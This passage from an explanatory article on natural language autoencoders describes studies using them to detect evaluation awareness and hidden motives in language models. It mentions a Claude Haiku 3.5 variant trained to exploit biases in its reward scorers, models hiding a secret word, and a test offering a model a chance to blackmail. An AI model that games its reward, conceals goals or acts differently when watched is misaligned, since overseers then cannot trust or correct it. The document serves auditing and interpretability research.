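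The contrast is clear, but the percentages depend on counting a response if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If tokens were independent, only 0.35% of descriptions would need to mention a test to produce a response rate of 16%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate the model's confidence. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly expressed it.

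The verbaliser might also recognise a test that the original model hadn't identified. Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name, and the verbaliser could infer the name from information about the task's format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure followed the model's own state by steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and the measure moved in the expected direction. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in each. These results support using the measure for comparisons, but they don't rule out inference by the verbaliser, because steering and rewriting can also change the clues available to it.

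### Finding information that isn't in the text

The strongest case for an NLA would be that it reveals information a reader of the transcript couldn't find. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that a tool that reads activations can only outperform one that reads the transcript if the activations contain such information, such as a secret added by fine-tuning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. An automated auditor had to discover this motive behind the model's many strange behaviours. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools. SAEs trained on the same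 generic text didn't reliably help.

That is a clear improvement, but the auditors still failed more than five times out of six. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the biases from invented documents, so its own weights contained some of the answer. Giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the biases when the activations come from a model that never learned about them.

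Experiments on fine-tuned models avoid this problem when the NLA comes from the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that such an NLA loses little FVE on lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to 12 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without using it. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14–27% of token positions. The verbalisers had never trained on these secrets, but they could have inferred them from hints in the text.

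*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this more directly. One of its tests asks for the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model under study, Qwen3-8B, tries to answer from the essay, using 32 wordings of the question, and separately from NLA descriptions of a few of its activations. If it succeeds only with the descriptions, the NLA has brought out something that the model doesn't report when asked. A more capable reader might still find the clues in the essay, without access to any activations.
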